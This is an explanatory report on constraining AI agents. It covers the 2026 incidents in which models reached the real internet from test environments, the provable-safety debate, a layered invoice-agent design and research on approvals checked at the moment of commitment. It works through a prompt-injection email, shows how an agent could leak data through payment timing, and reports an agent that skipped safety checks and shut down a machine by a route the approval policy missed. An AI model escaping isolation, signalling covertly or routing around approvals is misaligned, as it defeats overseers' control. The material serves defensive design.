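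In September 2026, Anthropic published its assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the open internet. The tests relied on the assumption that the models could not reach real systems, which the instructions did nothing to ensure. Anthropic also criticized the models' conduct, but it believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

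Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the error was in an environment that another company had built. The error went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't identify it until August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

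OpenAI had a similar failure that month. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to have only a stored copy of the web gained limited access to the internet during training. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company explained that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitors did catch this one, and OpenAI stopped the run.

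OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Later that month, as Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported, it decided to stop giving frontier models internet access during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the wider changes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises them:

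- Teams of OpenAI's own models try to escape from the isolated environments or reach the internet.
- If a research model does reach the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically.
- A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If that system becomes unavailable, output from the most capable research models stops too.
- A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before employees can use it, and another before its release to the public.

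These changes allow for isolation failing, and OpenAI doesn't claim that its environments are impossible to breach. The design is fail-closed because activity stops when the central system is unavailable. A halt limits how long a problem lasts, but the damage depends on what the model can do in that time. Thirty-five seconds is fast for people, but PocketOS lost its live database in a single request. The isolation covers only the research stage, since employees can later use the model with access to the internet and company systems.

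The invoice company can test its configuration much more simply. Before each session, a small program in the agent's environment tries to reach the bank's website and a few outside addresses, and the session starts only if every attempt fails. This catches a firewall that someone turned off for maintenance, but it doesn't cover addresses the program didn't try. If the company writes its network rules in a formal language, a solver like the one for Cedar can check every possible connection. The result applies only to the rules in the file, so someone still has to confirm that the machines are using that file.

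### The provable-safety debate

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that those for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Some researchers want to go further and base safety on mathematical proof.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only way to guarantee control over AI that is much more capable than people. However intelligent a system is, it can't do something that is provably impossible. They expect AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and checking a proof doesn't require trusting the AI that found it. They would extend the approach to hardware, which would operate only when certain conditions provably held.

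*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. These parts play much the same roles as the dynamics, the safe set and the safety argument in the braking example, but the world model might have to describe a power grid or a population instead of one car.

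Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols and that the world is too complex to translate into symbols accurately. Proving that a system will never harm people would require good models of human bodies and societies, and detailed data about their present state. Dickson doubts that AI will provide these soon. Even with such a proof, people would have to keep inspecting the real system to confirm that it still matched the one in the proof.

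The hardware faults support part of this objection. For decades, the standard model of memory left out the electrical effect of one row on another, so proofs that relied on the model left it out too. Supporters of provable safety can answer that engineers should include the physics of the chip and work out every pattern of use that could disturb a neighbouring row. That would deal with a known fault, but the disagreement is about whether a model can ever be detailed enough that the faults still undiscovered don't matter.

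Even when proofs become easier to produce, people still have to judge what to prove. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* makes this point about computer-checked proofs in cryptography, which depend heavily on how the theorem is stated, so human experts often have to check the statement. Tegmark and Omohundro could fairly reply that reviewing one page of specification is much easier than reviewing a million lines of code. That is true for a payment limit, but less clear for "cause no serious harm", which nobody knows how to specify at any length.

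### Is software the easier case?

There are good reasons to think hard invariants are easier to prove for software agents than for self-driving cars. A payment service's code describes exactly what the service does, and no such description exists for a road. Developers can also change software to make a proof easier. A company that finds its email system too complicated to analyse can put a small program with three operations in front of it and give the agent access only to that program, whereas car makers have to accept roads as they are. The verification of seL4, a real kernel, covers every possible system call, which is a stronger result than anyone has for a car in traffic.

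There are also reasons to think software is harder. In a physical system, a small error in the model usually causes a small error in the prediction, so engineers can add a margin. But one flipped bit raised the payment limit more than elevenfold, which a margin of a few percent would not have absorbed. Much of the agent's environment also consists of other companies' services, whose code is exact but hidden and can change overnight. Finally, an attacker looks for the weakest assumption in a design, and an agent persistently trying to finish its task might do the same, whereas the wet roads that brakes must handle aren't chosen to defeat them.

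Which answer is right depends on the statement to be proved. "The total paid this month is at most $5,000" concerns a number in a program that the company runs, and software is the easier case for statements like this. "No supplier loses money because of the agent" is about the suppliers, and proving it would require a model of their businesses as detailed as the one Dickson considers out of reach.

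## Combining the constraints in one agent

The invoice company uses all of these mechanisms because no single one protects it against theft, leaks and lost files. The agent runs on one machine. A gateway on another machine holds the keys and runs the programs that read and send mail, file invoices, read the ledger and make payments. The agent can use these programs only through the references it holds.

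### An honest invoice

Acme, an approved supplier, emails invoice 0412 for $480.

1. The mail program labels the email as untrusted and gives it to a quarantined model, which returns a supplier's name, an invoice number and an amount.
2. Trusted code finds Acme on the supplier list, converts the amount to 48,000 cents and confirms from the ledger that the company hasn't already paid invoice 0412. It then releases the three values to the agent, which never reads the email.
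3. The agent files the invoice through the add-only filing program.
4. The agent writes a short payment script, which compiles because Acme has the type `ApprovedSupplier`.
5. The rule engine allows the payment.
6. The payment service reserves $480 from the budget and holds the payment as a draft.
7. That evening, the service checks that Acme's bank details haven't changed since step 5. It sends the money, writes the ledger entry and emails Acme a receipt in a fixed format.

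### An email with hidden instructions

The next email contains an injected request to change Acme's bank account and forward the ledger. We assume the worst case, in which the owner has asked the agent to read the whole email and the agent tries everything the attacker could want.

| What the agent tries | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Change Acme's account in the supplier list | Capabilities: the agent has no reference to the list |
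| Pay the account number in the email | Types: the number isn't an `ApprovedSupplier`, so the script doesn't compile |
| Persuade an employee to enter the new account, then pay Acme | Policy: a forbid rule blocks payments until someone confirms the new details with Acme |
| Pay Acme $4,800 | Transaction limits: the maximum is $500 |
| Forward the ledger | Labels: once the agent has read the ledger, it can email only the owner and the accountant |
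| Replace last year's invoices with blank pages | Capabilities: the filing program refuses, and older versions are out of the agent's reach |

None of these checks stops a plausible false invoice. Suppose Acme bills the company $480 for paper it never delivered. Acme is on the supplier list, the invoice number is new, the amount is below the limit and the budget has room. Sending the payment to Acme's real account keeps the money from a stranger who broke into Acme's mailbox, but not from a dishonest Acme. This is another case of the specification gap, because the company wants to pay only what it owes and the rules don't check whether it owes the money.

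### The worst loss

A bound on the damage needs some assumptions:

- The bank account holds $60,000 and has no overdraft.
- An attacker chooses every tool call for 30 days, and nobody notices.
- Acme is working with the attacker. The other approved suppliers return any money that the company didn't owe them.
- Each constraint works as intended, and the agent has no way around it.

The spending limits are $500 per payment and, in any 30 days, $1,000 per supplier and $5,000 overall.

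| Constraint in place | Most money lost | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000, to anyone | Everything the company's account can open |
| Capabilities | $60,000, to Acme | The mail and the ledger |
| Transaction limits | $5,000, to anyone | Everything |
| `ApprovedSupplier` type | $60,000, to Acme | Everything |
| Labels, with amounts released from invoices | $60,000, to Acme | A few bits, through the agent's choices |
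| File versions and payment drafts | $60,000, to anyone, since nobody cancels a draft | Everything |
| Rules that check each payment alone | $60,000, to Acme, in 120 payments | Everything |
| All of them | $1,000, to Acme | A few bits, through the agent's choices |

The constraints do more together than the separate figures suggest. On its own, the $1,000 cap per supplier is useless, because the attacker can send each payment to a new account. The supplier list alone lets Acme take the whole $60,000. With both in place, Acme can take only $1,000. If k suppliers are dishonest and T days pass before anyone notices, the loss in dollars is at most

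⌈T/30⌉ × min(5,000, 1,000k)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. One dishonest supplier could therefore take $3,000 in 90 days.

The bound holds only if every assumption behind it holds. If the attacker gets past the supplier list, the loss rises to $5,000. If the spending counter fails, the loss rises to $60,000, because the remaining checks allow any number of $500 payments to Acme.

Disclosure has no such price, but we can count the bits disclosed. If the agent may pay suppliers after reading the ledger, it can signal to Acme by choosing when to pay. Each invoice offers 31 options (one of 30 days, or never), which is about 5 bits. Ten invoices could carry about 50 bits, enough for the company's bank balance but not for its ledger. A thousand invoices for $1 each could carry about 600 characters of text, and the spending limits allow that. The company should therefore also limit the number of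 invoices, or have the payment service choose the dates. If the service chooses the dates, the agent can still signal one bit per invoice by paying it or not.

### How valid constraints fail together

These bounds assume that the constraints work correctly together. Suppose a manager approves a payment to Acme at 10 a.m. and someone changes Acme's bank details at 11. If the payment service checks only that an approval exists, the money goes to an account the manager never saw. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security flaws that vendors had fixed in the agents Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval remained valid after the facts it was based on changed. For example, an OpenClaw user could approve a script, and the approval would still apply after someone rewrote it.

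In the other twelve, nothing changed after the approval, but the agent did something the approval didn't cover. For instance, Cursor showed the user a command without some of its arguments. Of the 17 flaws, 13 were in OpenClaw, so they don't show how common such problems are across products.

A subtler failure combines two approvals into one that nobody gave. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of Acme's bank record. Someone updates the record to version 8, and the manager gives approval 4 for the new version and then withdraws it. A careless system checks whether some approval is still live (approval 3 is) and whether some approval names the current version (approval 4 does). It then pays, although no live approval covers version 8. The two conditions differ in the order of their quantifiers:

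- Correct: there is an approval that passes every check.
- Careless: for every check, there is an approval that passes it.

Santos-Grueiro demonstrated this failure in constructed cases and didn't find it among the 17 flaws.

Another constraint can also stop the agent from undoing a mistake. Suppose the agent discovers from the ledger that it has paid Acme twice and needs to ask for a refund. Once it has read the ledger, it is no longer allowed to email Acme. Both rules are reasonable, but together they prevent the agent from getting the money back. The company could let trusted code send pre-authorised refund requests in a fixed format.

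Delegation causes trouble when two agents follow different rules. The invoice agent might ask a bookkeeping agent to settle Acme's account, and the bookkeeping agent might have a $2,000 limit because only employees used to give it work. Labels can also disappear between agents. If the invoice agent copies Acme's description of the goods into the ledger, a second agent that trusts the ledger may follow instructions in that description. Santos-Grueiro's *Context-to-Execution Integrity* prevents this by treating copied text as untrusted again whenever it reaches another agent that can act on it.

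### Checking at the moment of commitment

Several systems from 2026 address the gap between approval and execution by checking again at the moment an action takes effect. Shu's mechanism, BSC-R, creates a single-use token when it authorises an action:

token = MAC_k( action, π(state), n )

MAC_k is a code that only a holder of the secret key k can compute. The function π selects the security facts that justified the decision, such as who asked and which policy applied. The number n is one the system accepts only once. At execution, the service compares the token with the action and the current facts.

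In the simulated changes where the full token stopped every invalid action, a token covering only the action let through 61 percent of the invalid actions, and one covering only the facts let through 39 percent. The mechanism doesn't address prompt injection. In 2,847 attacked AgentDojo runs, it changed neither the attack success rate nor the share of tasks completed. This is expected because an injected payment passes the check if nothing changes after authorisation.

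Santos-Grueiro's CommitGate requires one complete justification for each action, including a live approval, current facts, finished prerequisites, a match with the exact action and a permitted route. The service that performs the action checks all this in the same indivisible step as the write. If a separate service keeps the approvals, it can issue a short-lived reservation for that one action. The reservation stays valid until it expires, even if the manager withdraws the approval, so with a ten-second lifetime the action could still go through up to about ten seconds after the withdrawal.

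Five models worked on 18 tasks in which someone withdrew an approval or changed a relevant fact partway through. The table shows how often three of the models, working without such a check, completed the task with an unauthorised action.

| Model | No notice of the change | Notice of the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 runs | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 runs | 0 of 36 |
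| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 runs | 10 of 36 |

Clearly telling the model that an approval has lapsed helps, but an approval can lapse after the last message the model reads. In a test of LangChain's standard approval step, the model had no turn between the lapse and the action, and LangChain carried out all 28 writes that were no longer authorised. CommitGate refused all 28 in matching runs. It added less than a millisecond on average, compared with a simpler authoriser, to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

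### Matching promises to assumptions

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way to look for gaps between components before an attacker finds them. For each component i, engineers write down what it assumes about its input, Aᵢ, and what it guarantees about its output, Gᵢ. In a chain of components, each guarantee must supply the next assumption:

G₁ ⇒ A₂, G₂ ⇒ A₃, and so on

For the invoice agent, the list might begin like this.

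| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Release check | The mail program labels every outside message as untrusted | The supplier is on the list, the amount is in cents and the invoice is unpaid |
| Rule engine | The three values have passed the release check | The rules allow this payment now |
| Payment service | The rules allow this payment when the money leaves | The company pays once, within its limits |

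The second and third rows don't match. The rule engine's guarantee holds when it makes its decision, but the payment service needs one that holds in the evening, so the service has to check again, as in step 7 of the honest run.

*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) adds two items to each component's contract: the fields it must leave alone and the changes it may make to other fields. In the payment example used to show why, a gateway approves a transfer to a merchant by a short name, and a second program converts the name into a bank account number. If that program substitutes the attacker's account, a permit issued afterwards matches the attacker's payment. The system therefore accepts the conversion only with a signed record from a trusted directory.

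Zheng and Yang tested this with 2,560 simulated attacks, the same set on which Shu's mechanism failed 25 percent of the time. A list of permitted tools stopped none of them. A policy check at the gateway, combined with a permit for the exact final action, let 65.6 percent through. The full chain of contracts blocked all the attacks, completed all 700 legitimate tasks and took about 7 milliseconds per action. They chose the 32 types of fault themselves and used no language model, so this result shows that the software does what its design requires. The 65.6 percent figure is more informative because both checks worked correctly and most of the attacks still got through.

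### Do agents need three layers?

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, make the stronger claim that safe agents need three separately certified layers, because the necessary information arrives at three different times. Their example is a robot that visits residents in a care home. Before the robot moves, one layer can check its plan against the caregiver's request and the home's rules. Once sensor data arrives, a second can find that Room 15 is closed for a medical procedure. A third can keep the robot from hitting a resident who steps into the corridor, but only while the robot is moving. They argue that a system with fewer layers must make some decisions too early or combine decisions that should be separate.

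This is convincing for the robot but fits the invoice agent poorly. One premise is that authorisation must come before execution because physical actions usually can't be undone in time, but the company can withdraw a draft payment until the evening. Another is that some dangers appear only during movement, but nobody can steer a bank transfer once it has started. The payment service can therefore check the rules, the current bank details and the limits together, just before it sends the money. Santos-Grueiro's experiments support this. A service that made all the checks itself and one with a separate monitor in front of it both refused all 12 unauthorised actions and allowed all 12 authorised ones.

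Bensalem and colleagues anticipate this reply, saying that a single component that makes all the checks in sequence has rebuilt the layers internally, with boundaries that outsiders can't inspect. This claim is hard to refute because they can redescribe any successful single component as a layered one. They are probably right about the more modest claim that some checks have to wait for information and that explicit boundaries make a system easier to audit.

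Their numerical example doesn't add much support. If the layers succeed with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, all three succeed with a probability of at least

0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77

This holds however the failures are related. Two other formulas should both be exact, but they give different results, 0.826 and 0.857, because their illustrative inputs are inconsistent. Bensalem and colleagues present a fourth formula as a lower bound, but it is an upper bound because it leaves out the chance that all three layers fail at once. It gives 0.830, more than the 0.826 that the exact formula gives for the same inputs. They describe the figures as illustrative and not as certificates for real use. Even 0.857 would mean that one task in seven went wrong.

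They also warn that layers built on the same language model can fail together. The invoice company avoids much of this risk by using ordinary code for every check.

### Refused work

Every added check can also refuse legitimate work. If six checks each wrongly refused 3 percent of invoices, independently of one another, a person would have to handle about 17 percent of invoices.

Some refusals happen because an approval is tied to more data than the action depends on. In Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests, each approval covered a whole record, and changes to fields the agent hadn't read caused 16 of 69 refusals. Under a similar rule, correcting Acme's phone number would cancel a payment that the manager had approved. Shu fixed a related problem in an early version, which refused valid actions when a service gave the same authorisation a new internal identifier. Busy records also cause refusals.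 When sixteen workers tried to update one record at once, only one succeeded, because its change made the other fifteen approvals out of date.

Stricter rules can improve security but leave many more tasks unfinished. Shu compared BSC-R with a more restrictive policy on AgentDojo. The stricter policy cut the rate of successful attacks from 1.6 to 0.1 percent, but the share of tasks completed fell from 80.6 to 69.4 percent.

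Tasks can go unfinished for reasons other than a refusal. *Context-to-Execution Integrity* reports 169 unsuccessful programming runs. The system couldn't parse the model's output in 73 of them and found no authorisation for the action in 61. In the other 35, it carried out an authorised action that didn't complete the task.

A refusal is less of a setback if the agent has something useful to do next. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, programming agents lost permission to publish to a live system but could still publish to a test system. Three of the models did so in 11 of 12 runs. The invoice agent could similarly file a refused invoice and add it to a list for the accountant.

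### Approval requests that nobody reads

People can deal with the refused cases if there are few enough to read. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs problems in cloud systems, can make hundreds of tool calls in a single incident. Mehta and Agarwal point out that the agent saves little work if a person has to approve every step, but that approving only the plan leaves everything after it unchecked. They describe a compromise in which the agent reads freely, waits for approval before making any change, and can't delete anything.

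Microsoft's documentation describes a looser arrangement. According to its *run modes* guide, a new agent starts in a mode where it asks for approval. But its reference page on run modes lists autonomous operation as the default for incident response plans and scheduled tasks, so the agent acts on those without waiting for approval.

An approval step also protects only the routes it covers. In one case, the agent was supposed to run five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine, but the logging service failed after the third. The agent relied on its memory of a similar case and shut the machine down anyway, by a route that the approval policy didn't intercept. Requiring more approvals on the other routes would not have prevented this and would have given people more requests to read.

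Mehta and Agarwal give a reason to expect approval fatigue, but they don't report how many requests people approve or how many they read properly. Microsoft is building a separate guard that rates each action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence for it is. Low-risk actions will go ahead without a person's approval. This should reduce the number of requests, though a risk rating can be wrong.

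Even a careful reviewer can miss a problem when each request appears alone. Suppose the company requires a second manager to approve any purchase over $500, and Acme splits the bill for a $900 printer into two $450 invoices, so each payment looks acceptable. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes showing the reviewer what the pending action would complete, in this case a $900 purchase. Unsafe actions fell sharply when the system also used this information to block actions.

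If the invoice company handles forty invoices a month and its agent asks for approval to file, pay and acknowledge each one, the manager gets 120 requests a month. Asking only about new suppliers, changed bank details and refused payments might reduce that to a handful, but the false $480 invoice wouldn't be among them. Adding a request for every payment wouldn't help much if the screen showed only "Acme, approved supplier, $480", because the rule engine would already have checked those facts. The manager would need to know something the rules don't cover, such as whether anyone ordered the paper and whether it arrived.
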